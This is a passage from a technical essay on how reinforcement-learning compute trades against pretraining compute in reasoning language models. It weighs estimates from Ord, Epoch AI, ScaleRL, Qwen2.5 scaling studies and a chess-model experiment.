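Jacob concluded that the effect Ord found was real but less extreme than Ord estimated. A slope ratio of 1.5 to 2 means matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as much RL compute, compared with 1,000,000 times in Ord's estimate. In the log-linear model, the best RL share would be 33–40% instead of 25%. Jacob added that the two slopes could be even closer in some kinds of training, such as RL with a fixed answer length.

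Jacob guessed these numbers rather than calculating them from data, although they happen to match the two middle rows of the table. His lower figure is better understood as a prediction that RL will scale better once developers invest more in tasks than as a correction to Ord's reading of the OpenAI plots. The slope in those plots already includes whatever flattening came from longer answers or overfitting, so dividing it by two again would count the effect twice in the wrong direction.

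Ord agreed that longer answers were part of the explanation. His first quick calculation suggested that they contributed only a little, but he then worked out the square-root argument above and found that they could halve the slope, which matches the factor of two he had measured between RL and inference. He added that if inference compute were worth as much as pretraining compute, order of magnitude for order of magnitude, longer answers could account for the whole gap. He was unsure about this and said it rested on some fairly big assumptions.

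If inference compute traded one-for-one with pretraining compute, that alone would lower Ord's estimate to 2, the top of Jacob's range. Their disagreement therefore depends at least as much on the value of inference as on RL. Ord's November 2025 preprint keeps the 1,000,000-fold figure and does not adjust for answer length.

### What happens when developers limit answer length

If the line flattens because answers get longer, limiting their length should make it steeper. Jacob pointed this out but thought developers had less reason to limit length when they were short of tasks rather than compute. Developers with few tasks want to learn as much as possible from each one, even if the rollouts are long.

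Some of the lengthening may be unnecessary. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) traced part of it to a flaw in GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used. GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the update by the answer's length. A long wrong answer therefore gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one, so wrong answers tend to grow longer during training. When Liu and colleagues removed both this division and an adjustment that gave extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, wrong answers stopped getting progressively longer and reasoning performance did not fall.

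Researchers disagree about how much this flaw matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that its effect in GRPO is small, because correct and incorrect answers roughly balance each other in each update. In GSPO, a related algorithm that adjusts whole answers instead of single tokens, correct answers dominate the updates and the model's answers tend to get shorter. The value of j therefore depends partly on the algorithm, and R1-Zero's curve doesn't necessarily apply to RL in general.

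Other researchers have changed the reward to favor efficient answers. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) reports 30% shorter answers and 4% higher accuracy across four models and seven benchmarks, and warns that simple length penalties reduce accuracy. But a constant 30% reduction in length would only shift the line, by about 0.15 orders of magnitude if compute is proportional to tokens. A method would have to slow the growth in answer length to change the slope.

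Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) make the most direct comparison in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*. They trained three models of roughly 1.5 to 4 billion parameters with length penalties of different strengths, using the same number of steps in all runs for each model and type of task. Accuracy usually rose with answer length up to a point, then leveled off or fell. On the 2024 AIME, the best penalized version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with answers of about 6,600 tokens, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. At least for this model, a moderate length penalty improved the score and presumably saved training compute. The benefit was less clear for Qwen3-1.7B, where the version without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best penalized one.

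This supports Jacob's view that developers can avoid some of the extra compute that longer answers require, but it doesn't show that doing so brings k down toward 1. The mathematics runs lasted 180 to 480 steps, while R1-Zero's lasted 10,400, and Nohara and colleagues compared final scores at different lengths instead of tracing how scores rose with compute. A moderate length penalty could raise the whole line of scores against compute without changing its slope.

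The harm from a limit also depends on how people use the model. When Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem, the most common answer was correct more often in models that wrote longer answers, even where single-attempt accuracy had stopped improving. Longer reasoning shifted the models' answers toward the correct one but also made them vary more between attempts. A limit that improves pass@1 could therefore lower the score of a system that takes a majority vote over many attempts.

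## How much pretraining the first reasoning training replaced

OpenAI's and DeepSeek's training curves show what more RL adds to a model that has already had some, but not how much pretraining the whole first round of RL replaced. To estimate that, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI calculated how much pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1 in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025). On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, it would have needed about nine times as much as it had. The RL probably used a small fraction of the compute that pretraining did, so each RL FLOP replaced dozens or hundreds of pretraining FLOP. However, much of that advantage came from longer answers, and it can disappear once the compute used to generate them is included.

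### Measuring the gain in pretraining compute

Ho and Berg measure the compute-equivalent gain, using a procedure from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Researchers measure a model's performance with training compute C, then with the same compute plus a new technique. They estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach the second score, and the gain is C′/C. According to the 2023 paper, the result applies to one family of models, and gains from a technique may interact with gains from scale.

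To apply this to reasoning models, Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and training compute of OpenAI's GPT models. They found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score and divided it by GPT-4o's training compute. The gain was about 9x on GPQA Diamond. It was of the same order of magnitude on MATH level 5, a set of high school competition problems, and on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of the AIME exam.

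Anthropic's Claude was the only other family with enough public data. Anthropic described Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking switched off as an upgrade of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Ho and Berg assumed that the newer model was the older one with reasoning training added. The gains ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central estimate of about 10x. A later Epoch AI essay, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, still gives roughly 10x for early reasoning models.

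Ho and Berg call their estimates highly uncertain. They had few data points, some models' training data may have included the test questions, and the pairs of models are partly guesses (o3, for example, may have come from GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o). The method also magnifies errors at high scores, where the curve flattens. On a logistic curve that rises from 50% to 73% with ten times the compute, raising a score from 50% to 55% takes 1.6 times as much compute, and raising it from 90% to 95% takes 5.6 times as much.

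Another source of error probably makes the estimates too low. Newer GPT models had better pretraining methods as well as more compute, but the curve is fitted as if compute caused all of their improvement. This makes pretraining compute look more effective than it was, so the curve reaches o1's score at too little compute.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in 2026, raises a more basic objection, listing RL with verifiable rewards among the changes that are "not really quantifiable" as improvements in efficiency. This objection is strongest for very large gains. Ho and Berg note that there isn't enough text to pretrain a model many orders of magnitude larger than xAI's Grok 4, so a large enough gain would correspond to a model that nobody could build. A ninefold increase over GPT-4o is far more modest, but it still applies only to the benchmark that produced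 it, and on a task where reasoning training brings no improvement, the gain is 1x.

### From a gain to a rate

If the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o is one unit, a ninefold gain means that RL replaced eight more units. OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute o1's RL used, but Ho and Berg thought that the reasoning models they studied most likely took less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts. Ord puts the total training compute of the first reasoning models at something like 1.01 times that of the base model. For DeepSeek-R1, whose scores are close to o1's, Epoch AI cites an estimate of 6 × 10^23 FLOP for RL, about 20% of its pretraining compute.

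If RL used 1% as much compute as pretraining, each RL FLOP replaced 800 pretraining FLOP. At 10%, each RL FLOP replaced 80, and at 20%, it replaced 40.

These rates are averages over all the RL a model received, so they can be favorable even when the slope is poor. With a slope ratio of 3, matching the gain from a ninefold increase in pretraining takes a 729-fold increase in RL compute, but that is still very little compute if RL starts from almost nothing. The next table continues the example beyond o1, with k = 3 and a first round of RL that uses 1% as much compute as pretraining. In each row, pretraining stays at one unit, and the third column gives the extra pretraining that would improve the model as much as the added RL.

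| Growth in RL compute, in units of pretraining | RL added | Extra pretraining with the same effect | Pretraining FLOP replaced per RL FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.01 | 0.01 | 8 | 800 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.09 | 1.15 | 13 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 0.9 | 1.15 | 1.3 |
| 1 to 10 | 9 | 1.15 | 0.13 |

Every tenfold increase in RL after the first row has the same effect as multiplying pretraining by 2.15, but takes ten times as much compute as the one before. The RL added in the last row is a poor use of compute, but the average doesn't show this. A model with no RL would need 90 units of pretraining to match the model in the last row, so each of that model's ten units of RL would still have replaced 8.9 units of pretraining on average.

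Ord describes the same pattern on a larger scale. He estimates that by November 2025 developers had increased RL compute about 1,000,000-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training. By his exchange rate, this increase in RL compute was worth a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute. Another 1,000,000-fold increase in RL compute would bring the same improvement but multiply the total cost by about 1,000,000.

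### Better answers and longer answers

The ninefold gain compares o1's long chains of reasoning with GPT-4o's much shorter answers, so it includes the benefit of writing more.

Users can switch Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking on or off, so the effects of training and longer thinking can be roughly separated. Ho and Berg compared the model's gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the two modes and found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally on a logarithmic scale. If the total gain is 10x, each contributes about 3.2x.

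Even with extended thinking switched off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Extended thinking multiplied its output by another 10 to 20. The half that Ho and Berg assign to training therefore includes some benefit from longer answers.

Ord used the same data to correct for this. He drew a trend line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different token counts and measured how far below it Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell. This gap, which is the improvement at equal length, was 6 of the 34 points gained on MATH level 5, 9 of 24 on GPQA Diamond, and 4 of 49 on Mock AIME. Longer answers accounted for the remaining 63–92% of the improvement. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had a better base model than Ho and Berg assumed, RL's share at equal length would be even smaller.

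Ord's split is the better measure of what RL does at a fixed answer length. Ord used a straight trend line, but longer answers still accounted for most of the gain when Ord tried an S-shaped curve instead. According to Ord, though, RL is what enabled the model to make productive use of chains of thought about 30 times as long, so the split doesn't show that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have gotten most of the improvement just by writing more. The gain from longer answers needs both the training and the extra tokens, so any division of credit between them is partly a matter of convention.

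The next table applies these splits to o1's ninefold gain. It is only a rough guide, because it combines OpenAI's total with proportions from Claude and assumes that benchmark points are proportional to orders of magnitude of pretraining.

| Basis for the split | Share of the gain at equal length | Compute-equivalent gain at equal length | Rate if RL cost 10% of pretraining | Rate if RL cost 1% |
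|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment for length | 100% | 9x | 80 | 800 |
| Ho and Berg | 50% | 3x | 20 | 200 |
| Ord, GPQA Diamond | 38% | 2.3x | 13 | 130 |
| Ord, MATH level 5 | 18% | 1.5x | 5 | 47 |
| Ord, Mock AIME | 8% | 1.2x | 2 | 20 |

Even in the least favorable row, each RL FLOP replaced two pretraining FLOP. The first round of RL was probably worth its training compute even without longer answers, but by a much smaller margin than the headline rate implies.

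### Charging the extra inference to RL

A developer can instead count the whole ninefold gain and add the compute used to generate the longer answers to the RL compute. The result then depends on how much people use the model.

Let D be the inference compute the model would use over its lifetime if answers stayed at their old length, in units of its pretraining compute. If every answer becomes 30 times as long, inference compute rises by 29D. Using nine times as much pretraining compute would also raise it. If parameters and training text grow equally, the model has three times as many parameters, and inference compute rises by 2D.

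With RL at 10% of pretraining, the reasoning model uses an extra 0.1 + 29D units of compute, and the larger pretrained model uses an extra 8 + 2D. The reasoning model uses less extra compute only if D is below about 0.3. Ord writes that leading developers already spend more on running their models than on training them, which suggests that D is often above 1. At D = 1, the reasoning model avoids 8 units of pretraining but needs 0.1 units of RL and 27 more units of inference than the larger model. Counting this inference lowers the exchange rate from 80 units of pretraining per unit of RL to about 0.3 per unit of RL and added inference combined.

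That calculation understates the value of RL, because people don't need long reasoning for every question. If only a tenth of the model's use involves answers 30 times as long, inference rises by 2.9D instead of 29D. The exchange rate at D = 1 is then about 8, and the reasoning model uses less total compute until D reaches almost 9. However, the larger pretrained model would also be better at the other nine tenths of questions.

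The increase in answer length also varies by benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, Ord found that most of the improvement required a bit more than ten times as many tokens. If every answer became exactly ten times as long, the two options would use the same amount of compute at a D of about 1.1.

### Reasoning training on GPT-2

The other example starts from a far weaker model, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. In *What If We Knew About RL on Chain-of-Thought in the GPT-2 Era?* (June 2026), Hugh Zhang fine-tuned it on worked reasoning and then trained it with RL. It reached 24% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. A fine-tuned 12-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had over 100 times as much pretraining compute, scored about the same.

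By the same reasoning as for o1, the added training replaced at least 99 units of pretraining, where a unit is now GPT-2's pretraining compute. The average rate would be at least 99 if fine-tuning and RL together used as much compute as pretraining GPT-2, and at least about 10 if they used ten times as much.

The result is somewhat surprising because Epoch AI had suggested that reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on models as small as GPT-2, and would become important only at the scale of GPT-4 and beyond. Zhang's experiment is evidence against the first part of that claim, at least for grade-school math. It doesn't show that RL alone would have worked, since GPT-2 had already learned from worked reasoning before RL began.

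The 100-fold figure also compares RL with pretraining as OpenAI did it in 2019 and 2020. Willison (2026) puts the cost of GPT-2's original training run, which used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week, at about $43,000. Nanochat, an open training project, now beats GPT-2's score on a group of 22 evaluations for about $73, using eight H100 processors for three hours. Part of this 600-fold saving comes from cheaper and faster hardware, and the rest comes from getting more out of each unit of pretraining. The same 24% would probably represent a smaller gain when measured against a modern pretraining recipe.

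Dividing the credit between fine-tuning and RL is hard, even with a score after each stage. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) applied fine-tuning, RL, or fine-tuning followed by RL to checkpoints from partway through pretraining. On GSM8K, RL alone performed about as well as the other two. When either stage can produce the same improvement, whichever comes first appears to produce most of it. However, those checkpoints may have been better prepared for RL than GPT-2, which may have solved too few problems for RL to work without fine-tuning first.

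A newer language model wrote Zhang's worked reasoning, which raises a larger accounting problem. GPT-2 benefited from that model's pretraining and any reasoning training it had received, but the comparison with GPT-3 counts none of this compute. Epoch AI points out that this is a general problem with distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute, but only because BERT already existed.

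The same problem affects some recent reasoning models. Before its RL stage, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning was trained on examples written by OpenAI's o3-mini. Epoch AI estimates that the RL stage used less than 0.01% as much compute as pretraining. If that stage were credited with a gain equivalent to a ninefold increase in pretraining compute, each RL FLOP would appear to replace at least 80,000 pretraining FLOP. Most of that would reflect training OpenAI had already done.

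How much of the newer model's compute to include depends on the question. For a developer today, the model already exists, so the worked reasoning requires little more than the compute used to generate it. But the question in Zhang's title is what researchers could have done in the GPT-2 era, when they would have had to write the reasoning themselves or do without it. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* offers some evidence that they could have managed without it, because its RL-only models were never trained on worked solutions. However, the practice problems came from OpenMathInstruct, which language models helped create.

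## ScaleRL: returns to reinforcement learning in an open large-scale study

A developer can't predict the gain from the next round of RL from a large gain in the first, and OpenAI's plots show only a few points without describing the training behind them. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured the returns in more than 400,000 GPU-hours of documented experiments. Scores in these experiments level off toward a ceiling instead of following a straight line on a logarithmic axis, so the exchange rate between RL and pretraining gets steadily worse late in a run. They also found that better methods can raise the ceiling and make scores rise toward it more steeply. However, their experiments don't show whether Ord's slope ratio for OpenAI's models is out of date.

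### The experiments and the fitted curve

Khatri and colleagues ran most of their experiments on one model with 8 billion parameters, which they first fine-tuned on examples of worked reasoning. The RL problems came from Polaris-53K, a collection of about 53,000 math problems with checkable answers. The team held back 1,000 of them, and after every 100 training steps the model attempted each one 16 times. The score is the average pass rate on these problems.

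The team tested individual design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours and combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL. They then removed one ingredient at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. In their two largest runs, they used the recipe to train the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours and Llama 4 Scout for about 50,000. Scout is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 17 billion of its parameters for each token.

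The curve they fitted to these runs is

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the RL compute used so far, and R(C) is the pass rate at that point. R0 is the pass rate before RL, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. On a logarithmic compute axis, the curve is S-shaped. The exponent B and the distance from R0 to A determine how steeply it rises around C_mid. A larger C_mid moves the curve to the right without changing its shape, as multiplying every compute value by a constant would.

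In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours put the ceiling at 64.5%, and the scores from the next 50,000 followed the curve closely. The fit left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when scores follow a different pattern. Refitting the curve to the whole run moved the ceiling by only one point. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, did much worse. Fitted to the same early data, it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. For Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the scores up to 45,000 GPU-hours.

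These forecasts are accurate, but they extrapolate over only a doubling of compute, or 0.3 orders of magnitude. An exchange rate for a GPT-sized jump involves factors of thousands or more.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both an S-curve and a straight line to the scores of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base during its first 200 steps of RL. The two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. The team then continued training to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute. The scores of the model trained only on math stayed closer to the straight line, while those of a version trained on math and coding flattened as the S-curve predicted. A straight line over part of a run, such as the one in OpenAI's o1 plot, is therefore weak evidence against a ceiling. Shen and colleagues had the same difficulty with their chess models and could not determine A without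 much longer runs.

### What saturation does to the exchange rate

Reaching a fraction f of the total gain takes C_mid × (f/(1 − f))^(1/B) of RL compute. If B is 1 and the model starts from zero, going from 50% to 75% of the ceiling takes 3 times as much compute, going from 75% to 90% triples it again, and going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by 11.

The next table applies this formula to the example and to the longest ScaleRL run, for which B is 1.70 and C_mid is about 10,900 GPU-hours. The last column assumes a constant pretraining slope and a slope ratio k of 2 at the midpoint.

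| Share of the total gain | RL compute relative to the midpoint, B = 1 | GPU-hours in the longest ScaleRL run | RL slope relative to the midpoint | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1x | 10,900 | 100% | 2 |
| 75% | 3x | 20,800 | 75% | 2.7 |
| 90% | 9x | 39,700 | 36% | 5.6 |
| 99% | 99x | 163,000 | 4% | 51 |

The slope ratio changes along the curve, so two researchers could study the same run and report very different exchange rates. According to the fitted curve, the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run produced 93% of the total gain, and the next 50,000 produced less than 5%. The average slope over that last doubling is about a sixth of the slope at the midpoint, so an estimate of k based on the last doubling would be about six times as high as one based on the midpoint.

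Once a model reaches its ceiling, more RL of the same kind can't replace pretraining. On the fitted curves, the 8-billion-parameter model levels off at about 65% and Scout at 71%, so the smaller model would never reach 70%, however long its RL continued. Scout also surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. But the two models differ in size and architecture as well as pretraining, so the six-point gap between their ceilings doesn't measure the effect of pretraining compute alone.

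Saturation also changes how a developer should divide a budget. In the log-linear model, the best RL share is the same at every budget. If RL instead follows the S-curve with B = 1, k is lowest at the midpoint, so the best RL share rises until RL compute reaches C_mid and then falls. Patel and colleagues found the same rise and fall in their single-layer networks. The decline depends on the ceiling staying fixed. If more pretraining raises the ceiling, RL has more room to improve the model, and the best RL share is larger than this calculation suggests.

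### What raises the ceiling

The ceiling depends on the training method as well as the model. The table shows the values Khatri and colleagues fitted to several ScaleRL runs. The standard run used batches of 768 attempts and allowed about 14,000 tokens per answer.

| Run | Ceiling (A) | Exponent (B) | Midpoint (C_mid), GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion parameters | 61.0% | 1.92 | 2,542 |
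| Larger batches (2,048) | 64.5% | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Longer answers (32,000 tokens) | 64.5% | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.0% | 1.65 | 4,242 |

Three repeats of the standard run suggested an error margin of about two points for the ceiling, so the differences in the table are probably real, but their sizes are approximate.

The result for longer answers helps answer a question raised by DeepSeek-R1, whether limiting answer length makes RL more efficient. Here the tighter limit got the model to its midpoint with less than a quarter of the compute, but lowered the ceiling by 3.5 points. A developer would therefore do better with short answers on a small RL budget and long answers on a large one.

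Larger batches involve almost the same tradeoff. In both cases, the midpoint comes at a little over four times as much compute, and the ceiling rises by 3.5 points. If a developer could keep raising the ceiling at that rate, each tenfold increase in RL compute would add about 5.5 points. That is far less than the slope within a single run, but it may be closer to what a developer gets over several orders of magnitude of compute. The estimate is based on only two comparisons, and the error margin is large relative to the gain.

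Numerical precision had an even larger effect in the early experiments. The software that generates attempts and the software that updates the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, which can distort training. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer reduced the mismatch and raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

The choice of loss function (the formula that turns rewards into updates) also mattered. The model keeps changing after it generates an attempt, so GRPO weights each token by how much its probability has changed since then. When that change is too large, GRPO can stop learning from the token. ScaleRL instead uses CISPO, which limits the weight but keeps learning from the token. In the early comparisons, CISPO reached a much higher ceiling than DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

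Other choices mainly affected speed. These included how to average the loss across attempts, how to rescale rewards and whether to penalize long answers. Generating attempts continuously, instead of alternating between generation and updates, also made training faster, partly by reducing idle time. Less idle time reduces GPU-hours but not FLOP.

The distinction between choices that affect the ceiling and choices that affect speed is less clear in the full recipe. When Khatri and colleagues removed one ingredient at a time from ScaleRL, the ceilings differed by about two points at most. Even the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the other improvements were in place. Switching from CISPO back to DAPO lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77, which means that reaching 90% of the gain takes 3.5 times the compute needed to reach 50%, instead of 3.0 times. Several ingredients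 apparently guard against the same problems, so their separate effects on the ceiling don't add up.

### Whether better recipes lower Ord's estimate

Epoch AI based its objection to Ord's slope on this study's comparison of ScaleRL with plain GRPO. On the fitted curve, the steepest slope per tenfold increase in compute is about 0.58 × B × (A − R0), so a recipe that raises either the exponent B or the ceiling A can lower k.

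But plain GRPO is a weak baseline. That run became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours because too many answers hit the length limit. OpenAI hasn't said which algorithm it used for o1, but o1's scores were still rising after a hundredfold increase in RL compute, so OpenAI's recipe probably had less room for improvement than plain GRPO did.

The curves also differ greatly in steepness. If OpenAI's RL line for o1 is part of an S-curve that runs from GPT-4o's 9% up to 100%, the S-curve's exponent is about a third, and the longer curve that includes o3 gives almost the same figure. The ScaleRL runs on math have exponents between 1.6 and 2.5. Going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes about 10 times as much compute with an exponent of 1.92, and about 500,000 times as much with an exponent of a third.

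A ScaleRL run therefore produces a short, steep curve on one collection of problems, while OpenAI's curve is long and gradual. OpenAI may have trained on a much broader mix of problems, so that only part of the compute helped with AIME, or it may have kept adding harder problems. Whatever the reason, doubling the slope of a ScaleRL curve wouldn't necessarily double the slope of OpenAI's.

The difference in scale is another problem. The comparison with GRPO comes from runs on a small model that were much shorter than the longest ScaleRL run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues give the same figure for R1-Zero's RL, though on older processors.

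Some evidence from larger models has appeared since. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by Xiaomi's LLM-Core team, describes RL on two mixture-of-experts models. The larger one has 1.02 trillion parameters and uses 42 billion for each token. Its score on DeepSWE rose from 58.4 to 72.6 over $2.6 million of RL. The smaller one, which uses 15 billion parameters per token, rose from 48.7 to 65.7 for $0.9 million, passing the larger model's starting score. Both improved steadily as spending grew. According to Cheng and colleagues, Meta has also reported log-linear gains for its Muse Spark model, but these are gains in training scores plotted against the number of RL steps. If answers got longer during training, the slope against compute would be lower.

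These results show that RL can keep improving large models, but neither compares a new recipe with an old one at the same scale, as Epoch AI's argument requires. ScaleRL supports the view that Ord's slope isn't a fixed property of RL, but it doesn't provide a better estimate for frontier models.

### How the returns depend on the base model

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 math problems. They modeled the error rate, the share of held-out problems a model gets wrong, as a power law:

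log(error rate) = E(N) − κ(N)·log(C)

N is the number of parameters, E(N) is a constant for each model size, and κ(N) measures how quickly errors fall as RL compute increases. Tan and colleagues write this exponent as k, but it isn't the slope ratio. The exponent follows κ(N) = K_max/(1 + N0/N), so it grows with model size but never exceeds K_max.

For the base models, one set of fits gave K_max = 0.135 and N0 = 13.1 billion. With these values, a tenfold increase in RL compute removes 10% of the remaining errors for a 7-billion-parameter model, 20% for a 32-billion-parameter model and 23% for a 72-billion-parameter model. The limit for an arbitrarily large model is 27%, so increasing model size beyond 72 billion parameters would raise the share only slightly.

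Returns depend on model family as well as size. Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3 models and found the same pattern with lower returns. Among instruction-tuned models, a tenfold increase in RL compute removes about 21% of errors for the largest Qwen2.5 model and 16% for a Llama 3 model of nearly the same size.

Tan and colleagues' formula has no ceiling below a perfect score, which seems to conflict with ScaleRL. Most likely, their runs were too short to show one. The largest used on the order of 10^20 FLOP, tens of thousands of times less than Beam's pretraining. They also fitted a formula with a lower limit on errors, and it matched the same data well. Their FLOP counts leave out generating attempts, but if generation multiplies compute by a roughly constant factor, the omission shifts the curves without changing κ.

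They also tested one of the reasons Jacob gave for poor returns to RL, reusing a limited set of tasks. With total training held fixed, a 7-billion-parameter model did about as well when trained on each problem 25 times as when trained on each once. At 100 repetitions, it began to overfit. Developers can apparently reuse tasks quite heavily before performance suffers, at least for math.

*IsoCompute Playbook* examines how to allocate a given amount of RL compute, using about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. It treats compute as the product of the number of problems in each batch, the number of rollouts per problem and the number of updates. The best number of rollouts per problem rises with total compute and then levels off. With more rollouts per problem, scores improve more slowly at first but keep rising for longer.

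Where this levels off depends on the model and the problems. On problems that the base model solved in 30–60% of attempts, 512 rollouts per problem worked best at high budgets, and going up to 2,048 didn't help. On problems it solved in about 6% of attempts or fewer, the best number leveled off sooner. The best number also fell to 256 when the training set shrank from 6,000 problems to 500, because longer training led to overfitting.

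Khatri and colleagues saw little effect from varying the number of rollouts per problem, but they tested only 8 to 32 and kept the total batch size fixed. Over a wider range, developers who add compute without adjusting the recipe will get less from RL than they could. A slope measured with one fixed recipe can therefore lead to an overestimate of k.

None of these studies varies pretraining compute independently. *IsoCompute Playbook* starts from three finished models, and the ScaleRL experiments use two. The larger Qwen2.5 models had more pretraining compute than the smaller ones, but they also have more parameters, and either could explain why they learn faster from RL. The studies therefore measure b, the return to RL, for particular models, but not a, the return to pretraining, or how b changes when a model of the same size gets more pretraining. Khatri and colleagues say a natural next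 step would be a scaling law that includes pretraining compute.

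## A chess experiment that varied both kinds of compute

To measure the exchange rate directly, researchers have to pretrain the same model by different amounts, give each version different amounts of RL, and compare the results. In July 2026 Shen and colleagues did this with small models that play chess. Under their fitted law, the best RL share is 20–28% of training compute, which implies a slope ratio of about 4 for a smaller model and 2.6 for a larger one. These numbers are for the chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt. If the model gets 16 attempts, more pretraining is often the better use of compute.

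### Why chess

Varying both stages in full-sized language models would take dozens of very expensive runs, and nobody knows exactly what their training text contains. Chess is much simpler. The chess models use only 81 tokens and write each move as a sequence of four: the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches, and a flag for special events such as check. A program can verify every move, and even models with a few million parameters can learn to play reasonably.

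The chess models went through the same training stages as a language model. In pretraining, they learned to predict the next token in human games from Lichess, a free chess site. Shen and colleagues pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, with compute budgets from 6.5 × 10^16 to 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP.

Supervised fine-tuning then taught the models to reason in chess moves, instead of words, before choosing a move. For each of 33,000 puzzles, a pretrained model sampled possible continuations of the game. The team merged these into a tree, wrote it out branch by branch, and added the best continuation as the answer.

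The RL stage used GRPO on other puzzles, each with a single correct line of play. The model earned a reward of 1 if all its moves matched the solution and 0 otherwise.

The team ran RL on 36 combinations of model size and pretraining, using four sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters). Most runs lasted 1,000 to 5,000 steps. They measured slopes only on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, because the stronger models were already close to their limit on the easy ones.

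### A law that covers both stages

The fitted law is

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log10 C_RL − log10 C_ref)

R is the predicted pass@1 and C_RL is the RL compute. L is the pretraining loss on games the model has not seen, N is the number of parameters, and T is the number of pretraining tokens. C_ref is a fixed reference point of 10^20 FLOP.

The function f(L) gives the predicted score after 10^20 FLOP of RL, and g(N, T) is the RL slope, written b in the log-linear model. For example, if f is 40% and g is 8 points, the predicted score is 32% after 10^19 FLOP of RL and 24% after 10^18.

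Pretraining therefore enters the law twice. It lowers the loss, which raises the score at a given amount of RL. The fitted formula is f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85·e^(−12.85L), so the part of the score above a constant 3 points doubles each time the loss falls by 0.054.

More pretraining tokens also make the RL line steeper. The slope follows g(N, T) = α + β·log10 T + γ·log10 N, where α, β and γ are fitted constants. In fits that each left out one model size, β was 1.6–1.9 points and γ was 0.4–1.4 points. A model pretrained on ten times as many tokens as another of the same size gains about 1.7 more points from each tenfold increase in RL compute, so a hundredfold increase for both widens the gap between them by about 3.4 points.

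In chess, the amount of pretraining data affects the slope more than model size does. Tan and colleagues couldn't separate these two effects in their experiments on Qwen2.5.

Loss and score are very closely related. Shen and colleagues ranked the runs by loss and by fitted score, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.93 at 10^16 FLOP of RL and 0.99 at 10^20. The slope is harder to predict, with a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of pretraining tokens.

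The team also tested the law on runs they left out of the fit. The typical error was 1.9 percentage points when they predicted the loss from model size and tokens, and 1.0 point when they used the measured loss. Two other model sizes, with 32 and 410 million parameters, gave similar errors of 2.3 and 1.7 points.

The law predicts a model's score more accurately than it predicts how the score changes during an individual run. With predicted losses, the law fitted more than half of the held-out runs worse than a flat line at each run's own average would have. Shen and colleagues point out that some runs barely improved, so even a small error is large relative to the change in score. Still, the exchange rate depends on slopes, which are the less certain part of the law.

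### The best split and the slope ratio it implies

For a model of fixed size, a developer can spend a larger budget on more pretraining tokens or on more RL. Shen and colleagues found the best combination they measured at each total budget. For the 20-million-parameter model, RL's share of the budget in these combinations rose from 5% to 32% as the total grew.

They then used the law to search for the best split at budgets between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOP, with models of up to 2 billion parameters. The best RL share was about 20% at the budget where the 50-million-parameter model first became the best choice, and about 28% at the budget where the 680-million-parameter model did.

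Shen and colleagues do not calculate slope ratios, but the ratios can be calculated from their shares. If the best share s equals 1/(1 + k), where k is the slope ratio, then k = (1 − s)/s.

| Source of the share | Best RL share | Implied k |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted law, 50 million parameters | 20% | 4.0 |
| Fitted law, 680 million parameters | 28% | 2.6 |
| Measured runs, 20 million parameters, low budget | 5% | 19 |
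| Measured runs, 20 million parameters, high budget | 32% | 2.1 |

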